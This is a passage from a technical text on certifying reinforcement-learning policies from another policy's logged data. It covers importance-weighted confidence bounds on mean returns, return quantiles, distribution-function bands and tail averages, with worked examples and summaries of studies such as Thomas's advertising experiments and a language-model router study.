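where t is the 95th percentile of Student's t-distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, or about 1.65 for large n. The formula would be exact if X̄ were normally distributed. The central limit theorem says that the distribution of X̄ approaches a normal curve as n grows, but it doesn't say how soon. Thomas mentions the common rule of thumb that 30 observations are enough. For 100-step weights like those in the table above, even a million would not be.

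A few very large weights usually make this bound too low, which is the safe direction. If one weighted return is so large that the others hardly matter, it raises X̄ by its own value divided by n and raises s/√n by about the same amount. Subtracting 1.65 times s/√n from X̄ then gives a negative number, so one extreme episode cannot produce a false certificate by itself.

The other method is the bootstrap, which estimates the distribution of X̄ from the data. It draws n values with replacement from the observed weighted returns, records their average, and repeats this 2,000 times. A simple bootstrap would take the 5th percentile of these averages as the lower bound. Thomas and colleagues use the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap, which adjusts that percentile according to how many of the resampled averages fall below the original average and how skewed the data are. It estimates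 the skew by leaving out one observation at a time. For data with a long upper tail, the adjustment makes the bound less conservative than the t-test's.

| Bound | What it requires of the weighted returns | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated empirical Bernstein | They are independent and never negative | Exact |
| Student's t-test | Their average is normally distributed | Approximate |
| BCa bootstrap | Resampling reproduces the distribution of their average | Approximate |

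An exact bound has an error rate of at most δ for any number of episodes, if the analyst knows β's action probabilities and the environment does not change. An approximate bound has an error rate close to δ when its extra assumption is close to true. Thomas and colleagues call a policy improvement algorithm safe if it uses the exact bound and semi-safe if it uses either approximate bound. They argue that the normality assumption may be a minor flaw compared with the assumption that the environment stays the same, and they point out that medical researchers routinely rely on the BCa bootstrap.

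That defence is reasonable for large data sets, but the approximate methods can be badly wrong on small ones when very low returns are rare. Suppose β and π both equal policy C, which returns 0.9 in 96% of episodes and 0 in the rest, so every weight is 1. A set of 30 episodes contains no zero returns with probability 0.96³⁰, or about 29%. The standard deviation is then 0, and both the t-test and the bootstrap give a lower bound of 0.9, although the true mean is 0.864. Their error rate is therefore at least 29% instead of the intended 5%. With the cutoff fixed in advance at 1, the truncated bound for the same 30 episodes is 0.60, because its last term remains even when the sample variance is 0.

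### How often the bounds were wrong

Thomas and colleagues compared the error rates of the three bounds on artificial data from a gamma distribution with shape 2 and scale 50. It has a mean of 100 and a long upper tail, which they considered similar to that of weighted returns. They computed 95% lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 values and counted how often, in 100,000 trials, each bound was above the true mean.

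The exact bound was never wrong. The t-test was wrong less than 5% of the time for small samples and approached 5% as the samples grew, while the bootstrap stayed around 5% throughout. Thomas repeated the experiment for his dissertation with 1,000,000 trials and samples of 5 to 2,000. The exact bound and the t-test performed as before, but the bootstrap's error rate was above 5%, though close to it over most of the range.

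An exact bound that is never wrong in so many trials is far more cautious than the user asked for. With 2,000 values from this distribution, the t-test would typically give a lower bound of about 97 on the mean, and the exact bound would be about 94. The exact bound remains looser for large n, where its margin is √(2 ln 40), or about 2.72, standard errors, compared with about 1.65 for the t-test. Matching the t-test's margin therefore takes roughly 2.7 times as many episodes, not counting those set aside to choose the cutoff.

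The gamma test is also easier than many off-policy problems. The gamma distribution's standard deviation is 0.71 times its mean, whereas the 20-step weights in the earlier example have a standard deviation more than nine times their mean. The test therefore gives little information about how the t-test and the bootstrap behave when a few episodes dominate the average. Thomas's gridworld and mountain-car experiments come closer to that situation, and the two methods' error rates were again around 5%, sometimes above it. He ran each experiment only 100 times, too few to distinguish 5% from, say, 8%.

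### Weighting each reward separately

The return is a sum of rewards, so its mean is the sum of the mean rewards at each step:

μ = E_π[r₁] + γE_π[r₂] + … + γ^(T−1) E_π[r_T]

The analyst can estimate each term separately. The reward at step t can depend on the actions up to that step but not on later ones, so it needs only the ratios of the first t actions. Writing wₜ for the product of those ratios, the per-decision estimate from one episode is

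w₁r₁ + γw₂r₂ + … + γ^(T−1) w_T r_T

This estimate is still unbiased because, whatever has happened up to step t, the ratios of the later actions average 1. Leaving them out therefore removes noise without changing the mean. In the earlier example, the second moment of the weight on a reward at step 10 of a 100-step episode would fall from 4.9 billion to 9.3. If the only reward comes at the end, as when a hospital scores a treatment by whether the patient survives, the per-decision estimate is the same as ρG.

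In Thomas's gridworld, the per-decision estimates from the same 500,000 episodes ranged from about 0.8 to 1.6, while the weighted returns ranged from 0 to 68. But the per-decision estimates did not suit the truncated bound, because truncation protects only against large positive values. Most moves have a reward of −1, and a large weight on a negative reward could in principle push an estimate down to about −10⁵⁸.

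Thomas's remedy is to subtract the lowest possible reward from every reward before weighting, then add the corresponding constant back. The estimate stays unbiased and can no longer be negative, but in the gridworld its largest observed value rose back to 60.5. The new policy reaches the goal quickly, and the large reward there is still multiplied by the product of all the ratios. Across his comparisons, this version typically had a mean squared error 1.5 to 15 times lower than that of the plain weighted return.

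This approach does not help bound a quantile. Whether an episode's total return falls below a threshold depends on all of its rewards together, so the weighted distribution function used in a quantile certificate generally needs the full weight ρ.

### Certifying a better click rate

Thomas used the per-decision estimate and the truncated bound to evaluate a policy for showing advertisements. Researchers at Adobe had trained a simulator on data from the website of a Fortune 20 company. At each visit, the policy receives ten numbers describing the user and chooses between two groups of advertisements. A click gives a reward of 1, and an episode covers ten visits by one user.

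Thomas generated 100,000 episodes. The current policy, which had a click rate of 0.00432, produced 90% of them, and a policy that chose between the two groups at random produced the rest. Including a random policy improves overlap, and Thomas notes that companies often use one for a small share of users because it makes the data easier to analyse.

| Quantity | Clicks per visit | Gain over current policy |
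|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 0.00432 | – |
| 95% lower bound for the new policy | 0.00447 | 3% |
| Point estimate for the new policy | 0.00484 | 12% |
| "True" rate of the new policy | 0.004957 | 15% |

The exact bound was high enough to justify the switch, although it certified less than a quarter of the actual gain. Thomas obtained the "true" rate by running the new policy in the simulator for 2 million episodes. The result therefore supports the statistical method but does not show that the policy would do as well with real visitors.

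Such a certificate can require far more records. In a similar experiment with another company's data, Thomas and colleagues used episodes of 20 steps and the plain weighted return. The new policy averaged 0.086 clicks per episode, about 12% more than the old policy's 0.0765. With 2 million episodes, their 95% lower bound was 0.077, barely above the old policy's rate, and with 5 million it was 0.0803. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22 with up to 20 million episodes. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the reduction in data came from shorter episodes and how much from per-decision weighting, but both should help.

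Thomas also plotted the lower bound for the new policy at every confidence level, so that a manager could see how likely different gains or losses were. He warns that each point on the curve holds at its own confidence level, but the points need not all hold at the same time. A manager who looks at the curve before picking the most convincing point no longer has the stated guarantee.

### Normalised weights and learned models

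Dividing by the total weight instead of the number of episodes also reduces the variance:

(ρ₁G₁ + … + ρₙGₙ)/(ρ₁ + … + ρₙ)

This normalised estimate always lies between the smallest and largest observed returns, so one very large weight cannot push it to 68 when returns range from 0 to 1. However, the estimate is biased. With a single episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is that episode's return under β, whatever π is. As the number of episodes grows, the estimate moves from β's mean return towards π's.

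Thomas got his highest lower bounds by combining a per-decision version of this estimate with the BCa bootstrap. However, when the new policy was worse than the old one and he had few episodes, the bounds exceeded the new policy's mean return much more than 5% of the time. He argues that this does little harm in policy improvement, because the bounds are still roughly valid for the old policy's mean and so rarely make a worse policy look better. That is true when the baseline is the old policy's mean or higher. But a hospital that would accept a slightly worse but cheaper treatment might set its baseline below that mean, and the same bias could then lead it to approve a much worse one.

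A doubly robust estimate uses a learned model to reduce the amount of weighting. Let Q̂(s, a) be the model's prediction of the remaining return after action a in state s, and V̂(s) the average of these predictions over the actions π would choose. The estimate from one episode is

V̂(s₁) + Σ γ^(t−1) wₜ [rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

The first term is the model's prediction for the whole episode. The brackets contain the model's error at each step, so the large weights multiply prediction errors instead of rewards. If the analyst fits the model on separate data and knows the true ratios, the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. If the model is perfect, the brackets average zero, so errors in the weights do not bias the estimate. This method also relies on the return being a sum, because it applies one correction per step.

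The brackets can be negative, so the analyst cannot apply the truncated bound directly to these estimates. A common alternative is an interval based on the normal distribution. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) gives conditions under which such an interval reaches its stated confidence level in large samples. The Markov assumption described below must hold, and the errors in the estimated weights and in Q̂ must both shrink faster than N^(−1/4), where N is the amount of data. The bias depends on the product of the two errors, which then shrinks faster than N^(−1/2), the rate of ordinary sampling error. Neither estimate has to be very accurate by itself, but an analyst with one data set usually cannot confirm that both are accurate enough.

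### Ratios of how often each state occurs

For long episodes, an analyst can avoid multiplying ratios altogether. The mean return depends only on how often the policy reaches each state and takes each action there, with later visits discounted. Let d_π(s, a) and d_β(s, a) be the discounted shares of visits to state s with action a under the two policies. Weighting each recorded reward by

d_π(s, a)/d_β(s, a)

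and averaging over visits gives the new policy's average reward per discounted step, and multiplying by the total discount gives μ. People usually call this a stationary-density ratio, because in a process that runs indefinitely the shares settle down to fixed values.

In the two-action example, if actions do not affect later states, the ratio is 1.5 for one action and 0.5 for the other. Its second moment is 1.25 whether the episode has 20 steps or 100. In most real problems actions do change later states, so the ratio also depends on how much more often π reaches each state. These frequencies are unknown, so the analyst has to estimate them from the records, using the fact that visits to each state must match the starts in that state plus the arrivals from other states.

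This calculation, unlike the product of action ratios, requires the Markov assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier events do not help predict what happens next. Shi shows that this assumption can fail in ordinary medical data, using hourly records of blood glucose, food, exercise and insulin from six people with type 1 diabetes. Two statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that the latest one, two or three hours of data were enough to predict the next hour. Neither rejected it for four hours, but with only six patients this is weak evidence that four are enough. An analyst who used only the current hour as the state could get wrong ratios and could not detect the mistake from the resulting confidence interval.

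Density ratios cannot replace ρ in a quantile certificate. Suppose an episode has two steps, each with a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. Half of all episodes return 0 if the two rewards are always the same, but only a quarter do if the rewards are independent. The visit frequencies and the mean return are the same in both cases.

### Later intervals for the mean

By 2025, researchers had many ways to put a confidence interval around an off-policy estimate of the mean. Shi sorts them by how they estimate the mean (a model of the environment, a learned value function, importance weights or a doubly robust combination) and by how they build the interval. The truncated bound of 2015 is one of the methods that combine importance weights with concentration inequalities, such as Hoeffding's and Bernstein's. Other researchers have since applied concentration inequalities to value functions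 and doubly robust estimates, and many use normal approximations or the bootstrap, which give approximate certificates.

CoinDICE (Dai et al., 2020) combines importance weighting with empirical likelihood. In general, empirical likelihood considers many ways of assigning unequal probabilities to the observations and discards those that make the data too implausible. The lower confidence limit is the smallest mean that the remaining assignments give. The interval can therefore be asymmetric when the data are skewed, whereas a normal interval extends equally far on both sides of the estimate.

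Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller addressed the problem of having little data in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples* (2021). Readers should use it with the erratum that Thomas lists beside it on his publications page.

Nearly all the off-policy intervals in Shi's survey assume a policy π specified in advance. When the analyst instead uses the data to search for the best policy, a valid interval for that policy's mean return is harder to construct, especially if several policies are equally good. Small changes in the data can then change which policy ranks first. Shi lists several specialised remedies, including modified bootstraps. Policy improvement algorithms can avoid the difficulty by choosing the policy on one part of the data and computing the bound on another.

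## Bounding a return quantile from another policy's data

A quantile is not an average, so the methods for bounding a mean return do not apply to it directly. They do apply to the score 1(G ≥ q), which is 1 if an episode's return is at least a threshold q and 0 otherwise. The mean of this score is the probability of reaching q, and weighting gives that mean under π from β's episodes:

Pr_π(G ≥ q) = E_β[ρ × 1(G ≥ q)]

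This is the weighted-return identity with G replaced by the score. If a lower confidence bound on the right-hand side exceeds 1 − α, then the fraction of π's episodes with returns below q is less than α, so the α-quantile is at least q.

In the treat-or-wait example, three of the four possible episodes return at least 4. Their weighted share is 0.25 × (2.56 + 0.64 + 0.64) = 0.96, so the 5%-quantile under π is at least 4, even though a quarter of β's episodes return 0.

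The weight has to multiply the score because, as Chandak and colleagues point out, weighting the returns themselves corrects only their mean. In this example, taking the 5%-quantile of ρG across episodes gives 0 instead of 4.

### Testing a policy on its own episodes

The data requirements are easiest to see when the data come from π itself, so every weight is 1. A failure here is a return below q. If π fails in more than 5% of episodes, the chance that 59 independent episodes contain no failure is less than 0.95⁵⁹, which is just under 5%. So 59 episodes without a failure are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of episodes return less than q. Lowering the limit to 1% requires 299 episodes without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 5%.

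A good policy can miss this standard, since one that fails in 2% of episodes has only a 30% chance of completing 59 without a failure. An analyst who decides in advance to allow one failure needs 93 episodes for the 5% limit, and allowing two requires 124.

These counts apply to a single threshold chosen in advance. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers all thresholds together. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true distribution function is nowhere higher than the observed one by more than

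√(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For δ = 0.05, this margin falls to 0.05 at about 600 episodes, so the analyst needs that many to certify the 5% limit even if none of them returns less than q. That is ten times as many as for a single threshold. The 1% limit takes about 15,000 episodes, compared with 299 for a single threshold. The inequality needs so many episodes in the tail because it uses the same margin at every threshold, although an observed share near 0 varies much less than one near a half.

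### Counting successes or counting failures

With weights, an analyst can prove the same claim in two ways:

- **Success side:** show that a lower bound on E[ρ × 1(G ≥ q)] is above 1 − α.
- **Failure side:** show that an upper bound on E[ρ × 1(G < q)] is below α.

The two expectations sum to 1, but their estimates sum to the average weight in the records, which may be 0.9 or 1.1. Almost all of that noise ends up in the success-side estimate, because most episodes succeed.

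The size of the difference is a matter of arithmetic, and the following figures are a constructed example rather than a published result. Take the two-action policies whose weights have a second moment of 1.25 per step, and let episodes last ten steps, so that the second moment of ρ is 9.3. Suppose that π fails in 2% of episodes, that the weights are independent of the outcome, and that α and δ are both 5%. Under a normal approximation, the margin of error shrinks to the available 3 percentage points when

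n = 1.645² × (variance of one weighted score) / 0.03²

| | Success side | Failure side |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the weighted score | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Its second moment | 9.3 × 0.98 = 9.13 | 9.3 × 0.02 = 0.186 |
| Its variance | 8.17 | 0.186 |
| Episodes needed | about 24,600 | about 560 |

At these sample sizes, the analyst would get a certificate about half the time. To raise that chance to 90%, the analyst would need about 77,700 episodes on the success side or 1,770 on the failure side. The 44-fold gap comes entirely from the weights. If every weight were 1, both variances would be 0.98 × 0.02 and either side would need about 60 episodes.

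### Why the cheaper form is riskier

The failure-side figure of 560 episodes depends on the normal approximation and on the only 11 or so episodes that would be failures, whose weights could be anything from 0.001 to 58.

It also depends on the assumption that weights and outcomes are independent. Suppose instead that an episode fails exactly when the policy takes its preferred action at all ten steps, as might happen with a drug that is toxic only after ten consecutive doses. Under π this has probability 0.75¹⁰, or 5.6%, so π breaks the 5% limit. Under β the probability is only 1 in 1,024, so a set of 560 records has a 58% chance of containing no failures. When it contains none, the failure-side estimate and its sample variance are both 0, and so is the normal upper bound. The analyst therefore wrongly certifies π in at least 58% of data sets instead of 5%.

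The same missing episodes do no such harm on the success side. Without them, the weighted successes average about 0.94, and the margin of error at 560 episodes is about 0.16, so the lower bound is typically near 0.79, far too low for a certificate. Missing a rare, heavily weighted episode always makes an estimate too low, which makes a lower bound more conservative but can push an upper bound below the true value.

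For the same reason, truncating large weights keeps a lower bound valid but not an upper bound. An exact failure-side bound requires a known cap W on the weights. Here W is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the empirical Bernstein inequality adds a term that depends on W. With that term included, the failure side needs about 22,400 episodes and the success side about 97,200, so the ratio between them falls from 44 to about four.

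Truncating the weights doesn't solve the problem on the success side either. To certify the 5% limit, the analyst has to account for more than 95% of π's total probability, so truncation can remove very little. In this example, π clears the limit by 0.03, and truncating the weights at 40 would remove 0.017 of that margin. A mean certificate can often tolerate a larger loss, because the new policy's mean may be well above the baseline.

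### The gap in real records

Bourigault and Bourigault (2026), in *Coverage Cliffs in Off-Policy Quantile Certification*, compared the two forms on records of actual outcomes. Each episode has a single decision, in which a router chooses the language model that will answer a request. The operator sets a budget, and a request fails if it costs more. Their data came from RouterBench, a collection of 36,481 prompts with the results of five models.

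There were 32 candidate routers. The table gives the number of logged requests at which each form certified a router in 90% of trials, with α and δ both at 5%. Both columns use empirical Bernstein bounds.

| Share of requests sent to a random model | Weight cap W | Failure side | Success side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 1,900 | 26,700 |
| 50% | 10 | 3,600 | 12,700 |
| 20% | 25 | 8,600 | 13,700 |

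The gap shrinks from a factor of 14 to 1.6 as the cap rises, partly because the term that depends on W is the same on both sides. Stricter limits widen the gap. For α = 1% and fully random logging, the failure side needed 8,600 requests to reach a 90% certification rate, and the success side did not reach it even with 300,000.

The choice also affected which router the operator would deploy. With 3,640 requests, the failure-side bound certified a router in all 300 simulated logs, and the success-side bound did so in 0.3% of them. Without a certificate, the operator kept a reference router. The average quality of the deployed router was 0.607 with the failure-side bound and 0.305 with the success-side bound.

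Bourigault and Bourigault also proved that better statistical methods cannot always eliminate the gap. A failed request has a success score of 0 whichever model answered it, so someone with only the weighted success scores can tell that failures occurred but not which model caused them. On a class of problems built for the proof, every method limited to those scores needs more data by a factor of order (1 − α)/α. That ratio is 19 for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit.

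A company that deletes its raw logs can avoid this by also keeping the sum of the weights and the sum of the squared weights for each candidate router. Subtracting the corresponding success totals from these sums gives the failure totals, which are enough to compute the failure-side bound exactly. An analyst who still has the full episodes can compute either bound, but has to choose which one to use before looking at the results.

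In a separate test, they certified a router that chose between language-model configurations under a limit on output length. The certificate bounded the share of over-long answers at 9.7%, below the allowed 10%. On 2,000 new problems, 102 answers (5.1%) were too long. One correct certificate is encouraging but cannot confirm that the certification method has an error rate of 5%.

These experiments all involve single decisions, for which the cap W is modest and easy to find. For long episodes, the cap is a product over steps, and an exact failure-side bound can become useless for the same reason an untruncated bound on the mean can.

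### Choosing the threshold after seeing the data

So far the analyst has fixed q in advance. A hospital would usually prefer to know the highest q that its records support. It cannot try many thresholds and report the highest one that passes, because each test adds another chance of a false result.

One solution is to fix a list of thresholds before looking at the returns, then test them in increasing order, each at the full error rate δ, until one fails. The last threshold to pass becomes the certified value b.

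The analyst doesn't have to divide δ among the tests. If more than a share α of episodes return less than some threshold, the same is true of every higher threshold. To wrongly certify any of these thresholds, the analyst must pass the test for the lowest one on the list, which happens with probability at most δ.

This procedure is simpler when the records come from π itself. With 59 episodes, every threshold up to the lowest observed return passes and every higher one fails, so the lowest return is a valid 95% lower bound on the 5%-quantile.

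With weighted records, testing thresholds in increasing order can make the analyst stop too early. Suppose one episode has an enormous weight and a return of 30. It inflates the sample variance of the success scores at every threshold up to 30, but not at higher ones. The success-side test might fail at 25 even though it would pass at 35, and the analyst has to stop at 25. Starting the list far below any useful threshold makes such an early stop more likely.

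The alternative is to divide δ among the thresholds. The union bound justifies this, since the chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the separate chances. With ten thresholds, each test has an error rate of 0.5%, and the normal margin grows from 1.645 to 2.58 standard errors. Keeping the margin the same width takes about 2.5 times as many episodes. All ten results then hold simultaneously with probability at least 1 − δ, so the analyst may pick any threshold that passes. Bourigault and Bourigault divide δ over every combination of router and threshold, so an operator can choose both after seeing the results.

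### A band around the whole distribution

Chandak and colleagues extended this idea to every threshold at once. Their method, called UnO (for universal off-policy estimator), starts with an estimate of π's cumulative distribution function:

F̂(g) = (1/n) × [ρ₁ × 1(G₁ ≤ g) + … + ρₙ × 1(Gₙ ≤ g)]

F̂ is a step function that rises by ρᵢ/n at the return of episode i. The estimate is unbiased at every g, and its largest error over all g tends to 0 as the number of episodes grows. But with finite data, the steps have different heights and need not add up to 1. The DKW inequality assumes equal steps that add up to 1 and episodes from a single distribution, so it does not give a confidence band for F̂.

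UnO instead computes confidence intervals at a small number of returns, called key points. At a key point κ, the true F(κ) is the mean of ρ × 1(G ≤ κ), so any valid confidence interval for a mean can be used. The intervals' error rates must add up to at most δ so that, by the union bound, all the intervals are correct with probability at least 1 − δ.

Because a distribution function never decreases, the intervals at the key points also bound F at the returns between them. For example, an upper bound of 0.03 at a return of 20 also holds at every lower return, and a lower bound of 0.4 at a return of 50 also holds at every higher one. The resulting upper and lower step functions form the confidence band.

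The lower bound on the α-quantile is the return at which the upper staircase first reaches α. Suppose the upper limits on F are 0.01 at a return of 10, 0.03 at 20 and 0.08 at 30. The 5%-quantile must be above 20, because at most 3% of episodes return 20 or less. The band gives no higher bound, even if the true quantile is 29. Adding a key point at 25 might raise the bound, but it would leave less of the error rate for the other points and so widen their intervals.

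Chandak and colleagues therefore use 5% of the episodes to look for the key points and the division of δ among them that give the band the smallest area, then compute the band from the other 95%. They set the number of key points to the logarithm of the number of episodes, which is about 12 for 100,000 episodes if the logarithm is natural. An analyst who wants only one bound can instead choose the key points to make that bound as high as possible. For a single quantile, one well-placed key point may be enough, and the method then reduces to testing one threshold.

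The upper staircase needs upper bounds on F at low returns, so it has the failure-side problem again. When the weights have no known cap, Chandak and colleagues refer to a theorem from their earlier work on the variance of returns. It is also valid to compute a truncated lower bound on the success side and subtract it from 1, but this again needs the success side's much larger amount of data.

Their experiments used three simulated problems:

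- insulin dosing for type 1 diabetes, where an episode is one day;
- a recommender system, where the reward represents the user's interest in an item;
- a gridworld in which the agent sees only part of its state and two behaviour policies generate the records.

In the first two, the behaviour policy followed the near-optimal evaluation policy half the time and otherwise chose at random, so no single step could have a ratio above 2. A hospital's old and new treatment rules might differ much more. The gridworld records came from one such mixture and another that followed the evaluation policy three-quarters of the time.

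The UnO experiments used 30 trials with δ = 0.05. The estimates of the distribution, mean, variance, median and tail average approached the true values on all three problems. The band's bounds on the mean were competitive with the 2015 bound designed for the mean alone. For the variance, UnO often needed a tenth of the data that a specialised bound did. The bounds on the median tightened faster than those on the variance and tail average, which depend heavily on rare returns.

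A bootstrap version gave much tighter intervals, but without a guaranteed error rate. Unlike the bounds from the band, the bootstrap intervals do not automatically hold simultaneously, so Chandak and colleagues computed each of the four intervals at an error rate of δ/4.

Thirty trials are too few to check whether a method is wrong 5% of the time, because a method with no errors in 30 trials could still have a true error rate above 9%. The median results also give little indication of how many episodes a certificate on the 5%-quantile would require.

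A band of this kind holds for one data set of a size fixed in advance. An operator who recomputes it every week and stops as soon as it supports the new policy loses the guarantee. Other bands stay valid however often the operator checks them. *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) gives one that holds simultaneously for all quantiles and all sample sizes, for problems with one decision per episode. *Time-uniform confidence bands for the CDF under nonstationarity* (2023) includes a weighted version for outcomes whose distribution changes over time. *Anytime Valid Confidence Bands for Distribution Functions* (2026) gives a weighted band that assumes no upper limit on the weights.

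### Why weights for single steps no longer work

Weighting each reward separately works for the mean but not for a quantile, because the score 1(G ≥ q) is not a sum over steps. If a patient's total is 48 after nine steps and the threshold is 50, the score depends on the tenth reward, so the weight has to cover all ten actions.

However, the analyst can leave out the later ratios once the result is certain. If rewards are never negative and the total passes q at step 4, later rewards cannot turn the episode into a failure, and the remaining ratios average 1 whatever has happened so far. In the treat-or-wait example, every episode that begins with treatment returns at least 6. For q = 6, the analyst therefore needs only the first action's ratio, which reduces the second moment of the weighted score from 1.74 to 1.28. This does not help when a treatment has a single reward at the end.

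Huang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Markov Decision Processes*, regard the lack of an obvious step-by-step form as one of the main obstacles to using learned models for return distributions. They overcame it with a recursion. Let F_s(g) be the probability that the remaining return from state s is at most g. After a reward of r, the rest of the episode must return at most (g − r)/γ for the total to stay within g, so

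F_s(g) = E_β[π(a|s)/β(a|s) × F_s′((g − r)/γ)]

where s′ is the next state. Applying this equation repeatedly until the episode ends produces the full weight ρ again, so the recursion alone does not reduce the variance. It does, however, let the analyst use a model's prediction at every step.

### Normalised weights and a model of the returns

The same group had already studied contextual bandits, in which the decision-maker sees some information, chooses one action and receives one reward per episode. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared several estimates of the distribution function. The simplest is F̂, capped at 1. Another divides by the total weight instead of n, so it always ends at exactly 1. As with the mean, normalising the weights introduces some bias.

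Their doubly robust estimate adds a model. Let M(g; x, a) be the model's prediction of the probability that the return is at most g for a patient with characteristics x who receives action a. Let M(g; x) be the average of these predictions over π's actions. Each episode contributes

M(g; x) + ρ × [1(G ≤ g) − M(g; x, a)]

As in the doubly robust estimate of the mean, the weight multiplies only the prediction error, and under the same conditions a poor model causes no bias.

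Even a crude model can greatly reduce the number of episodes needed. In the ten-step example, suppose the model predicts a 2% chance of failure for every patient. The variance of one episode's contribution is then 9.3 × 0.98 × 0.02, or about 0.18, whether the analyst counts successes or failures. Under the normal approximation, either count needs about 550 episodes, compared with 24,600 for counting successes without a model. The rare heavy weights are still a danger, because they multiply prediction errors that may not appear in the records.

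In the version for longer episodes, the model makes a prediction at each step and the next step's estimate corrects it:

F̂_s(g) = M(g; s) + π(a|s)/β(a|s) × [F̂_s′((g − r)/γ) − M(g; s, a)]

Here the model has to predict the entire distribution of the remaining return from every state, which is harder than predicting its mean. Even a perfect model removes only the variance that comes from weighting β's choice of actions. Random variation in the rewards and in the patient's response remains, and the weights of earlier steps still multiply it.

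These subtractions can make the estimate negative or make it fall as g rises, which a distribution function cannot do. Huang and colleagues correct the estimate by replacing its value at each return with the highest estimate at that return or any lower one, then clipping the result to the range from 0 to 1.

Huang and colleagues tested the single-decision version on two classification data sets, treating the correct label as the best action. The behaviour policy followed the evaluation policy 10% of the time and otherwise acted at random. Over 500 runs on the PageBlocks data, the doubly robust estimate needed about a tenth as much data as the weighted estimates to reach the same accuracy. On the OptDigits data, where the model was poor at first, the doubly robust estimate did worse than the weighted estimates on small samples but better on larger ones.

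Huang and colleagues tested longer episodes, of 200 steps, on a diabetes simulator and on Cliffwalk, a gridworld in which the shortest path runs beside a slippery cliff. The doubly robust estimates were more accurate than the weighted ones on both problems, although the model alone sometimes did better with very few episodes.

They also compared estimating F directly with estimating the probability of exceeding g and subtracting it from 1. Outcomes in Cliffwalk are costs, so exceeding a high g is a failure. Counting these failures gave much better estimates of the bad tail than counting the episodes that stayed below g, which agrees with the arithmetic above. (For rewards, one remark in the paper reverses which form suits which tail, but this contradicts the paper's own variance formulas.) Using whichever form had the lower sample variance at each g never did worse than either form alone.

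Better estimates have not yet produced better certificates. For the clipped weighted estimate in the single-decision case, the largest error over all thresholds is at most

√(8w² ln(4/δ)/n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where w is the largest possible weight. If every weight is 1, this takes about 14,000 episodes to reach a margin of 0.05. A two-sided DKW band takes 738. The guaranteed margin for the doubly robust estimate is even wider, about 4.5 times as wide with 10,000 episodes, because the proof allows for a very bad model. In the ten-step example, the corresponding guarantee for longer episodes would need over 4 billion episodes to reach a margin of 0.03. An analyst who wants a usable interval from a doubly robust estimate currently has to accept an approximate one.

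Huang and colleagues proved that, for large samples and in the worst case, no estimator can have an expected largest error below a constant times √(E[ρ²]/n). When E[ρ²], the second moment of the weights, grows exponentially with episode length, so does the number of episodes needed. A good model can help in a particular problem, but no method can beat this bound in every problem.

A small error in the estimated distribution function F can change a quantile greatly, though it changes many other measures of risk only slightly. If returns lie between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 in F changes the mean by at most 0.01. But policy C fails in 4% of episodes and has a 5%-quantile of 0.9, and raising its estimated failure rate by one percentage point lowers that quantile to 0. Huang and colleagues note that a band still gives a valid interval for a quantile in such cases, but say they can't tell how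 quickly the interval shrinks as data accumulate. Neither of their papers tests a quantile, so the only evidence for this use is the accuracy of the estimated distribution.

### The worst return no longer matters

Replacing the return by a score of 0 or 1 also limits the range, whereas a lower bound on the mean return must allow for very bad returns that happen not to be in the records. With 600 episodes from the policy itself and returns between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality subtracts 0.05 from the average return. If a return could be as low as −1,000, it subtracts 50, even if no recorded return is below 0.9. The margin for the probability of failure is 5 percentage points in both cases.

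The same holds for weighted episodes, because ρ × 1(G < q) lies between 0 and the largest weight, whatever units the hospital uses for returns. The analyst does not need to know the worst possible return, or even whether there is one. In UnO, the worst possible return matters only if the band cannot certify any key point, in which case it becomes the lower bound on the quantile.

If each of policy C's failures returned −1,000 instead of 0, its mean would fall from 0.864 to about −39. Its 5%-quantile would still be 0.9, and certifying that quantile would take the same number of episodes.

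## Bounds on the tail average, the variance and a single outcome

A quantile certificate holds however bad the worst possible return is. A certificate on the tail average (CVaR) depends on the worst possible return, because it averages over the worst episodes, including some so rare that they may not appear in the records. The only safe assumption about these missing episodes is that they have the worst possible return.

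### The tail average

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived bounds on the tail average that work by moving probability to the bad end of a confidence band. Suppose the upper staircase of a 95% band limits F to 0.01 at a return of 10, 0.03 at 20 and 0.08 at 30, and no return can be below 0. The worst distribution that fits these limits has 1% of episodes at 0, another 2% at 10 and another 5% at 20. Its worst 5% of episodes therefore average

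(0.01 × 0 + 0.02 × 10 + 0.02 × 20)/0.05 = 12

Whenever the band is correct, the true tail average is at least 12. The same band gives a lower bound of 20 on the 5%-quantile. If a return could be as low as −100, the bound on the tail average would drop to −8, while the bound on the quantile would stay at 20. Chandak and colleagues apply this construction to the weighted band in UnO, so it also works with records collected under another policy.

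When the records come from π itself and the band has the same margin everywhere, the bound has a simple form. Pariente and Indelman (2025), in *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies*, state it for costs. For returns it becomes

CVaR ≥ (ε/α) × G_min + (1 − ε/α) × (average of the worst α − ε of the observed returns)

where G_min is the worst possible return and ε = √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) is the margin of the DKW band. A share ε/α of the tail is set to G_min whatever the records contain. The table applies the formula to policy A, whose returns spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, with α and δ both at 5% and G_min = 0. It assumes that the observed returns match the true distribution.

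| Episodes | Share of the tail set to the worst return | Lower bound on A's tail average (true value 0.605) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100% | 0 |
| 2,400 | 50% | 0.30 |
| 15,000 | 20% | 0.48 |
| 60,000 | 10% | 0.54 |

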